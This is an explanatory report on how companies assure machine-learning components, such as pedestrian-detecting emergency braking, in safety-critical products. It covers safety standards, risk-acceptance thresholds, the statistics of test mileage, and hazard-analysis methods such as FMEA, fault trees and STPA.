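# How companies assure AI in safety-critical products before deployment, and what government laboratories could add

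## What assurance means and why machine learning strains it

In safety engineering, assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a product is safe enough, and of showing other people the grounds for that confidence. Engineers developed its methods for systems such as aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill and safety must be judged before there is an accident record to judge it by. Companies now want to use machine learning in the same kinds of product. A learned component, such as one that detects tumours on a scan or people in front of a car, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Before release, the company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and be able to justify that decision. The established way of doing so depends heavily on engineers knowing how the product works inside, which they mostly do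 not know for a learned component.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Pedestrian emergency braking is a good example because the task is small and one complete attempt to assure it has been published. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a braking system called SMIRK. They released it with its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in an industry-grade simulator. A neural network draws boxes around objects in each camera image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. When the system recognises a pedestrian ahead, it brakes.

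A hazard is a state of the product that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Two obvious hazards here are that the car fails to brake when someone is in its path and that it brakes hard on a clear road. Either can happen without hurting anyone, because the pedestrian may jump aside or the road behind may be empty. Risk therefore combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, adopts this definition from the international standards bodies. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place.

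The car may fail to brake because a cable has worked loose or a programming error has frozen the software. Functional safety is safety against harm from such faults in electrical, electronic or software systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers it for cars. The car may also fail to brake because the network misses a man carrying a large box, even though nothing has broken. This is a functional insufficiency, which a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers. Borg and colleagues note that a system can satisfy the functional safety standard and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings badly.

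How often that happens depends on where the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers design the product. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD, but the evidence for the learned part alone still came to 34 documents and data sets.

An integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function, according to the risk it controls. ISO 26262 has four levels, from A to D, with D the most stringent. To assign one, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily someone could still control the outcome. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking at level D and the loss of a front or rear camera at level B. An automatic emergency brake may therefore get a higher level for braking when the road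 is clear than for missing a pedestrian, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian.

### Testing, compliance and certification

People often use "assurance" loosely to mean testing, verification or validation, each of which is narrower. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes these activities. A test checks one specific function against pass or fail criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what the user needs. If a car stops short of a dummy on a test track, it has passed a test. Assurance also includes explaining why that result is evidence about how the car will behave on a wet street at dusk.

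Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, and that the rest has to come from a thorough understanding of the system's internal design. They also distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, a distinction that a test score tends to blur. A detector may find 99% of the pedestrians in a test set while its developers have little idea whether the figure would hold in another city.

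A company can meet every legal requirement that applies to it and still have weak grounds for believing that its product is safe. In Britain, according to the IET, the authorities expect a company to demonstrate safety, which for familiar technology it normally does by conforming to standards. Where no suitable standard exists, it can argue from first principles. Much of AI still lacks a suitable standard. In 2024 the IET found no generally agreed body of knowledge on what process would be sufficient. A cross-sector specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when the comment period on its third part closed in April 2026.

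Certification is formal approval of a particular thing by an authority or accredited body. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. This is because hazards arise in the software's surroundings. A network that detects pedestrians can hurt someone if it is connected to a lorry's brakes, but not if it is used in a photo album. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the network is safe before specifying its use.

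### The traditional sequence

Bloomfield and Rushby simplify the established process for critical systems, such as flight control, to eight steps. For the braking car, the steps are as follows.

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world the product works in: roads, weather, traffic, the driver, and the ways in which the sensors can fail.
2. **System requirements.** They state what the product should achieve in that world, without saying how. The car should stop or slow before it strikes a pedestrian.
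3. **Hazard analysis.** They search for circumstances in which the product, meeting or missing those requirements, could lead to harm.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set constraints and acceptable failure rates, and they add defences, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones that the safety measures bring with them. A fire-suppression system can itself fail.
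6. **System specification.** They describe how the product works, down to the software.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build it, and show that both the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** They put the claims, arguments and evidence together so that someone can decide whether to allow the product into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry mostly uses elementary methods such as code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and testing. The failures occurred in requirements validation and the steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor. The engineers had not dealt properly with the likelihood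 and consequences of that fault.

This is a sweeping claim, and it concerns software that people wrote line by line. It matters here because machine learning weakens verification, which had a clean record, and makes it harder to write requirements, which were already the source of the problems.

### Where a learned component breaks the sequence

The word "pedestrian" is hard to define in a specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, a person going on foot, and concludes that "person" would be a better term. The dictionary definition leaves out a wheelchair user and a child on a scooter, while "person" includes them but also includes the passengers of a passing bus. Better wording will not fully solve this. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a checkable definition has to end in terms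 that can be compared with the input, which is an array of pixels. Any definition of a pedestrian relies on further concepts that have no definition in pixels either. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) calls the result a semantic gap, where the conditions for a complete specification of the intended function are missing.

Engineers can narrow the gap by writing testable requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK, turns "identify a pedestrian" into a requirement that no bounding box be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. This specifies how closely a box must fit, but the people who label the images still decide who counts as a pedestrian. The data set therefore serves as part of the specification, and the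 *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that it must meet the quality requirements for a specification, including completeness.

Ordinary specifications are incomplete too. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which does not cover a broken signal or a police officer waving the car through. But when a conventional system misbehaves at the broken signal, an engineer can trace the behaviour to the rule and rewrite it. A neural network contains no such rule, only a great many numerical weights, none of which implements the requirement about pedestrians in a way that a reviewer could read. The training algorithm is ordinary software, and the IET accepts that engineers can assure it against conventional standards. However, they cannot trace the trained network's behaviour back to a requirement in the same way. In the view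 of Bloomfield and Rushby, this leaves black-box methods such as random testing and robustness checks, which provide very low confidence.

Because the behaviour comes from data, flaws in the data become flaws in the product. The IET warns that a system trained on images of people of only one ethnicity may fail to identify others. SMIRK's developers generated their training images in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues found that this particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, which teach the network what is not a pedestrian. This is understandable, since a street contains far more kinds of object than any simulator's catalogue. The team also found that the formula they used to choose among trained models encoded essential trade-offs. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian, and in a learned system that decision can be built into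 a scoring formula that no safety engineer has reviewed.

Two practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described clients whose specifications were clear and precise but impossible to meet with the available data. Two accounts are weak evidence of how common this is, but they show the usual order of work reversing, with engineers learning what they can promise only after looking at the data.

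Once in service, the car encounters inputs unlike anything in training. Conventional software also receives unexpected inputs, but an engineer can give a temperature sensor a valid range and reject readings outside it. No comparably simple check shows whether a street scene resembles the training images. The inputs also drift as seasons change and sensors age. One remedy is a runtime monitor, a separate function that triggers a safe response when the learned component's input or output looks unreliable. SMIRK has one for unfamiliar images. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such guards where checking an answer is simpler than producing it. Pedestrian detection meets that condition only partly. A guard can easily limit how long the car brakes unnecessarily, but to notice a pedestrian the detector missed, it would have to be a good detector itself.

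When a model drifts, the IET expects the company to retrain it, repeat testing, verification and validation, and update the assurance case before the system returns to operation. Engineers can often work out which functions a small edit to ordinary code affects, but retraining may change all of a model's weights at once, so evidence gathered on the old model does not automatically apply to the new one.

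The developers of a general-purpose model do not know where customers will use it, so they cannot describe its operating environment or analyse the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby leave that work to whoever builds the application.

### The dispute over integrity levels

Functional safety standards connect risk to engineering practice through tables. Engineers determine the integrity level, look up the tables for that level, and choose from the listed measures. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach can hardly carry over to machine learning. Any new measures for data and training should be as effective at each level as the existing measures are for programmed software, but the standards don't specify how effective those are. Their numerical targets apply to random hardware faults, and they treat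 every software fault as systematic, so they provide no benchmark for the new measures.

If one uses the numbers anyway, typical learned classifiers fall short of the strictest level. The general industrial scheme runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4, and a SIL 4 function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical learned classifiers between one in ten and one in a thousand, which is 10 to 10,000 times higher. For railways, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts model accuracies of 80–99% with a SIL 4 limit of less than one hazardous failure per 100 million hours, and reports that railways do not currently use AI where the higher levels apply.

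The two figures in the railway comparison count different things, so although the shortfall is probably real, they do not show how large it is. At ten images a second, a detector that is right on 99% of images makes 360 errors an hour. Most of those may be harmless because the detector gets the next image right a tenth of a second later. The danger is that it misses the same person in every image, and an accuracy figure does not show how often that happens.

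*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defends the levels. Hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box and bases the level on what happens if the box fails, whether it contains a program or a neural network. Engineers can therefore determine the level by the usual methods, and only the rules for assessing whether the system has reached it need to change.

This defence seems right, but it does not answer most of the opposing argument. It concerns the step from a hazard to a level, whereas Adler and Klaes object chiefly to the step from a level to a list of measures. One can use the levels to grade how much rigour and evidence a function needs and still reject the lists. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) comes close to that position. It adapts the existing car standards, but its introduction states that detailed requirements for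 AI are not possible, and it relies on an assurance argument written for each project.

The drawback is that different auditors may reach different verdicts on such an argument. One finding of the workshop that Adler and Klaes held with industry, insurers and standards bodies was that auditors lack objective criteria for reaching the same verdict. The defence of the levels also leaves open what evidence a learned detector would need to earn level D. More of the same testing is unlikely to be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that critical systems need different methods from everyday systems, not just a more intensive use of the same ones.

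### Who takes part

Several organisations share the work of assurance. A supplier may build the detector and vouch for certain properties of it under stated assumptions. The manufacturer puts it into a vehicle or machine and is responsible for the safety of the intended use, while the operator, such as a railway or a robotaxi company, is responsible for the actual use. Adler and Klaes give the example of a component that finds workers by infrared camera and assumes that body heat shows through their clothing. Unless the factory that runs the machine is told about this assumption, nobody there will know that a thick insulated jacket can hide a worker from the camera. Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect, which limits how far manufacturers and operators can examine their reasoning.

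Assessors from outside the development team examine the work. ISO 26262 distinguishes an audit, which examines whether the process met its objectives, from an assessment, which examines whether the product did. Regulators set the legal conditions and, in some sectors, grant permission to operate. A government laboratory is a research or measurement body that the state owns or mainly funds and that does not license products. One such laboratory, Dstl, published its own guide and funded the IET guidance.

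## How safe is safe enough, and why testing alone cannot show it

Before a company can argue that a product is safe enough, someone has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. An acceptance criterion is a condition the product must meet before the company accepts that risk. It has to be fixed in advance, because a company that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can usually find one that the product meets. Several criteria are in use, and the same vehicle can pass one and fail another.

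### Five thresholds

Road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this definition, which allows some risk, with everyday usage, in which "safe" tends to mean free of all danger. A car built to the everyday meaning would have to drive so cautiously that it would be of little use.

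The definition does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 26262 contains no explicit acceptance criteria. This mattered less for driver assistance because the driver could overrule the system, so human ability served as the reference for accepted risk. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task without a person supervising, which removes that reference. European Union law requires manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria themselves.

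A positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing them in 2017. The idea can also support releasing vehicles early. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from an American research organisation, suggests that vehicles released early might improve faster and so save more lives in the long run. It also warns that the public reaction to a crash could stop the industry.

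Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport, which published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), considers careful and competent a higher standard than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The law reform bodies whose work led to the Act had consulted on this standard and two others: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and an overall record better than the average driver's. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use.

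International rules also use the careful driver as a benchmark. Nolte and colleagues found that, under both the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Under those rules, at least, absence of unreasonable risk is close to the British standard.

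British health and safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. Since a Court of Appeal judgment in 1949, they have had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a company with a good safety record must still adopt cheap safety improvements.

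In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to American and European regulatory guidance, this limit comes from past accident rates. Serious accidents once occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Dividing that share among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic conditions gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each condition. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

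### Two hard cases

An automated vehicle could halve total road deaths and still kill more cyclists than human drivers do. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Cyclists accounted for 1,148 of those deaths, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. If the automated vehicle had replaced every human driver that year, cyclist deaths could have doubled to 2,296 even as total deaths fell to 18,320.

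This vehicle has a positive risk balance by a wide margin. Allowing it would save more than 18,000 lives a year, but cyclists would bear an extra risk, without being asked, so that other people could be safer. The UN and EU wording does not resolve this conflict, because it refers to an overall level of risk, which could fall even as the risk to cyclists rises. Halving the deaths caused by average drivers also does not prove that the vehicle is as safe as a careful driver.

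The British draft's sixth principle includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The vehicle would probably not meet this principle, although "disproportionate" leaves room for some increase. In a second document titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Many respondents wanted safety to improve for every group of road users, not just on average, and several asked for incident data broken down by type of road user.

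Applying the test of reasonable practicability means asking instead why the vehicle hits cyclists and what it would cost to prevent this. If a better side-facing sensor would solve the problem at moderate cost, the company must fit it, however many other lives the vehicle saves. Under aviation's rule, failure to detect a cyclist would be a condition with its own limit, so improvements elsewhere could not compensate for it.

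In the second case, the vehicle has an excellent record but drives into a parked fire engine in clear daylight, which no attentive human would do. This is acceptable under a positive risk balance if it happens rarely enough, but never under a standard based on a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault. The careful and competent standard falls somewhere between the two. A careful driver would not have hit the fire engine, but even careful drivers make mistakes, and the Department for Transport considers it unrealistic to expect automated vehicles to have no collisions. The department also expects them to behave differently from people at times, which may introduce new risks.

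Under the test of reasonable practicability, much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the crash. Once the company knows the cause, it must fix the problem unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This seems sensible in the second case, because such a crash suggests a defect that every vehicle in the fleet shares, whereas a human driver hitting a fire engine is little evidence about other drivers.

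No single threshold handles both cases well, so a company needs an overall criterion, a separate one for each group that could end up worse off, and a rule for crashes that a careful driver would have avoided.

### Principles or numbers

A regulator can express a threshold as behaviour that the vehicle must show or as a rate of harm that it must not exceed. The British draft uses behaviour. Its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

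1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
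10. suit the territory where they operate.

The tenth principle also applies to comparisons with human drivers. The data on those drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for practical reasons. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Safety varies between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made regional collision records unreliable. Collision statistics become available after a vehicle is authorised, whereas examiners can test its behaviour beforehand. In workshops the department commissioned, members of the public also tended to describe careful driving as a set of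 behaviours rather than a statistic.

The trade association techUK supports this choice. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, it calls the careful and competent standard demanding and welcomes principles based on behaviour rather than numerical targets. It also wants regulators to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. techUK has an interest in a standard its members can meet, but the department's practical objections to a numerical target hold regardless.

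The law firm Stewarts wants the draft principles to be tougher. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain that the draft says vehicles should seek to minimise risk, while the firm proposed requiring them to take active steps to do so. The firm also objected that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. Their article takes no position on numerical targets.

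Respondents whom the Department for Transport does not name supported numerical standards. One suggestion was to require vehicles to be ten times safer than human drivers, and another was to require them to be as safe as the safest drivers, defined as a given percentage of the total. A number makes it clear when a company has failed to meet the standard, while "careful and competent" is harder to define. A few respondents noted that case law gives no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving. The department also recorded the complaint that "absence of unreasonable risk" may be too vague to apply.

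The behavioural approach rests on the department's belief that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers, but the department offers little evidence for this. A driving examiner can pass a person after a short test because people who drive well in it have much else in common, including ordinary eyesight and some understanding of the world. A learned detector, however, may handle every situation in the test and still miss an unusual object a year later. Some respondents proposed judging the quality of design, testing and engineering before release, then comparing vehicles with human drivers as data accumulates. That seems more workable than using one approach for both stages.

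### The rule of three

The amount of data that a numerical target requires follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of causing a death in every mile, independently of what happened in the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean miles, set this probability to 5%:

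e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no events occur in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n* per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no events in *n* miles would have been less than 5%.

The American traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive it about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000011) without a death. Potter gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles, but the full-year figure is the better benchmark because the first half of the year tends to be safer than the second.

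Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) made this argument well known in the car industry. From the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a death rate 200 times the human one.

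The same calculation gives very different answers for different kinds of harm. The last column assumes 100 vehicles in continuous use, averaging 25 miles an hour.

| Event to avoid | Benchmark rate | Event-free use needed | Time for 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash, US 2013 | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 26 days |
| Reported injury, US 2013 | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 65 days |
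| Any road death, US 2025 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million miles | 12.5 years |
| Cyclist's death, US 2025 | 0.035 per 100 million miles | 8.7 billion miles | 400 years |
| One catastrophic aircraft condition | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | 3,400 years |

Before release, test driving can therefore show something about crashes and injuries, but very little about deaths. Crashes are an unreliable stand-in for deaths because an automated vehicle might have far fewer minor collisions than people do and still have rare, severe ones. The row for cyclists also shows that it would be hard to check the sixth British principle by counting deaths, because a criterion for a small group needs much more data than one for everybody together.

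These distances are minimums. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 273 million miles, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. A vehicle ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. After a single death, the total distance needed rises to about 431 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just putting an upper limit on it, would require observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate means about 8.8 billion miles.

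The required test distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would reduce the 273 million miles to 63 million. The distance also varies by place, because death rates do. NHTSA estimates 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island in 2025 and 1.59 in New Mexico, which correspond to test distances of about 640 million and 190 million miles. A careful and competent driver presumably has a lower death rate than the average, but nobody can calculate the corresponding distance without an agreed figure for that rate.

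Most test cars also have a trained person at the wheel, ready to take over. If that person prevents a crash, the mile is recorded without a death but doesn't show that the car can drive safely alone, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done. Companies generally accumulate large numbers of rider-only miles, driven with nobody at the wheel, after release. Waymo did, and its vehicles crash less often than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

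Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made the underlying argument about hand-written software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge, treats every failure rate as equally plausible, and then observes *t* hours without a failure, the probability of a further *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). This is one half when *s* equals *t*, so even a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure would give only an even chance of getting through the next billion.

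Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products, good development practice and backup versions of the software. They found that none of it could justify confidence that a program was as reliable as aviation requires, though the program might be. Aviation authorities do not ask for a demonstration of that reliability. They rely on more rigorous development for more critical software, much as ISO 26262 does with its integrity levels.

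### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same over all *n* miles. When a company changes the software, the new version has its own *p*, and strictly speaking its test record starts at zero. If a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 50 million miles a year and receives a new version every three months, each version drives 12.5 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound for that version is 24 deaths per 100 million miles, about 22 times the human rate. The fleet could run for decades without any version's upper bound getting much closer to the human rate.

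Discarding all the miles driven by earlier versions would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the vehicle's behaviour unchanged. But adding together miles from different versions assumes that no update made the vehicle worse, and the company also needs evidence for that. This evidence is harder to get after retraining, because a correction that helps the detector find people in wheelchairs may make it slightly worse at finding cyclists at dusk.

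The same problem arises when engineers fix the cause of a crash. They may be right that the crash cannot happen again, but they cannot remove it from the record and still count the crash-free miles before and after it, because the version that crashed drove those miles.

### Using earlier evidence cautiously

Bayesian methods can give the old miles some weight, along with evidence from design reviews and analysis. The difficulty is choosing the starting belief, called the prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and no engineer has grounds for so much detail. A curve chosen for convenience can also produce confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

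Strigini, Littlewood and others have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to road testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor makes only a limited statement that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle is at least ten times safer than a human driver. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

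This is easy to work out for one such statement. Let *b* be the human death rate and *ε* a lower rate, and let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that the vehicle's rate is no higher than *ε*. The least favourable prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the rest just above *b*, where the vehicle fails the criterion but is most likely to produce a clean record anyway. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver is

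*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*bn*)].

With *ε* at a tenth of the 2025 human rate and *θ* at 90%, the vehicle needs about 75 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence, instead of the 273 million required under the rule of three. If *θ* is only 50%, it needs 297 million. In the Bayesian method, the 95% is a degree of belief about this vehicle, whereas in the rule of three it describes how rarely a bad vehicle would produce a clean record. Even so, the comparison shows that the Bayesian method saves test miles only when the earlier evidence is strong.

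The same reasoning applies to an update. Suppose a company is 95% confident that the old version was ten times safer than a human driver, and 90% confident that the update has not made it worse. These doubts may not overlap, so a cautious assessor adds the 5% to the 10% and has 85% confidence in the new version. Reaching 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers would take about 122 million death-free miles. Gathering better evidence about the update could cost much less than driving that far.

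The method helps little with aviation's limit, because nearly all the confidence has to exist before testing begins. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a failure condition is ten times rarer than required would still need about 830 million failure-free flight hours to become 95% confident that it meets the requirement.

The result also depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. If the company claims 90% confidence in its car when its evidence supports only 80%, it will stop testing after 75 million miles when it should have driven 157 million. Engineers are particularly likely to be overconfident if they have missed a hazard, because their estimate leaves it out.

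## How companies look for what could go wrong

A company can only reduce or test for a hazard that somebody has thought of. Engineers search for hazards using several methods, each with a different starting point: a dangerous behaviour, a broken part, an accident, a wrong command or a difficult situation on the road. The example of automatic emergency braking, which may fail to detect a pedestrian or brake unnecessarily, shows what each method finds and what it leaves out.

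### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways the vehicle could malfunction and the situations in which that would matter. They rate each combination for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an integrity level. The result is the same as adding the three numbers, where a total of ten gives level D, nine C, eight B and seven A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

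Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, used a simulator to rate the risk of an emergency braking system failing. They switched the system off without warning the driver, who never braked, and ran 12 standard tests in which one car closes in on another. They rated severity as S3 if the speed difference at impact was 36 km/h or more, and controllability as C3 if the driver had less than three seconds before the collision. Every situation got the highest exposure rating. Seven tests were rated level B, one was rated A, and three needed only quality management. The remaining test, in which the car ahead braked hard when it was only 12 metres away, was rated D.

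Sini and Violante still assigned level B to the safety goal as a whole, because they regarded following at 12 metres as misuse that a warning sound could discourage. This is questionable, since they say the analysis has to cover foreseeable misuse, and tailgating is very easy to foresee. Other engineers might well have kept level D. Earlier research that Sini and Violante cite found that different groups of engineers rated the same safety goal differently and sometimes changed their minds. A simulator makes the speeds repeatable, but people still choose the thresholds and decide which results to set aside.

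Their tests included no pedestrians and no unwanted braking. An analysis of those two hazards might look like this (the ratings are illustrative):

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Level | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a pedestrian on a city street | 3 | 3 | 2 | B | Brake for any pedestrian in the car's path |
| The car brakes fully on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D | Never brake fully when the path is clear |

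ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of today's ISO 21448, describes one remedy for the second hazard, which is to limit how hard the system may brake. A false detection then causes only moderate braking. Because the limiter prevents the level D event, engineers have to develop it to level D. This is feasible because the limiter is a small piece of conventional software. The learned detector no longer has to meet that level for this hazard, but a braking limiter cannot help with the missed pedestrian.

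### Failure modes and fault trees

Once engineers know which behaviours are dangerous, they look for causes. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. For each one, the analyst records how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system with radar, a camera and automatic braking. The analyst scored each failure's severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores. A fault in calculating brake pressure, for example, scored 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. The ranking deserves little weight because the published scale gives higher scores to failures that are easier to detect, the reverse of normal practice.

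The worksheet also lists wrong output from the radar or camera, caused by a software defect or a device failure. That entry leads to requirements such as warning the driver when the camera stops working. But a learned detector can miss the man with the large box even when nothing has broken, and neither cause covers that. An analyst could add "does not recognise an unusual pedestrian" as a failure mode, but a list of parts does not prompt anyone to do so. FMEA also considers one cause at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations.

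A fault tree shows which combinations of failures could lead to an accident. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as hitting a pedestrian without braking, and repeatedly asks how it could happen. The answers form a diagram, with causes joined by "and" if all of them are needed and by "or" if any one is enough. Suppose that the car brakes if either the camera or the radar detects the pedestrian, and that each misses one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But if heavy rain at dusk also defeats both sensors in one encounter in 1,000, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. In this invented example, an analyst who left out the rain would overlook most of the risk. With the rain in the tree, the company can require the system to recognise such weather and warn the driver.

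### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the system as a set of loops, in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it wrongly, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. They then look for possible causes. For the command to brake, the results might be:

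| Unsafe command | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path | Brake whenever a collision is otherwise likely |
| Given wrongly | The car brakes hard on a clear motorway | Confirm the obstacle with a second sensor before braking hard |
| Given too late | The car starts braking when it can no longer stop | Start early enough to stop from any permitted speed |
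| Stopped too soon | The car releases the brakes when the pedestrian passes behind a post | Keep braking for a set time after losing sight of the pedestrian |

The requirements conflict because waiting for a second sensor delays braking for a real pedestrian. Discovering this on paper is useful. In an FMEA worksheet, the two problems could easily end up under different components with nobody comparing them.

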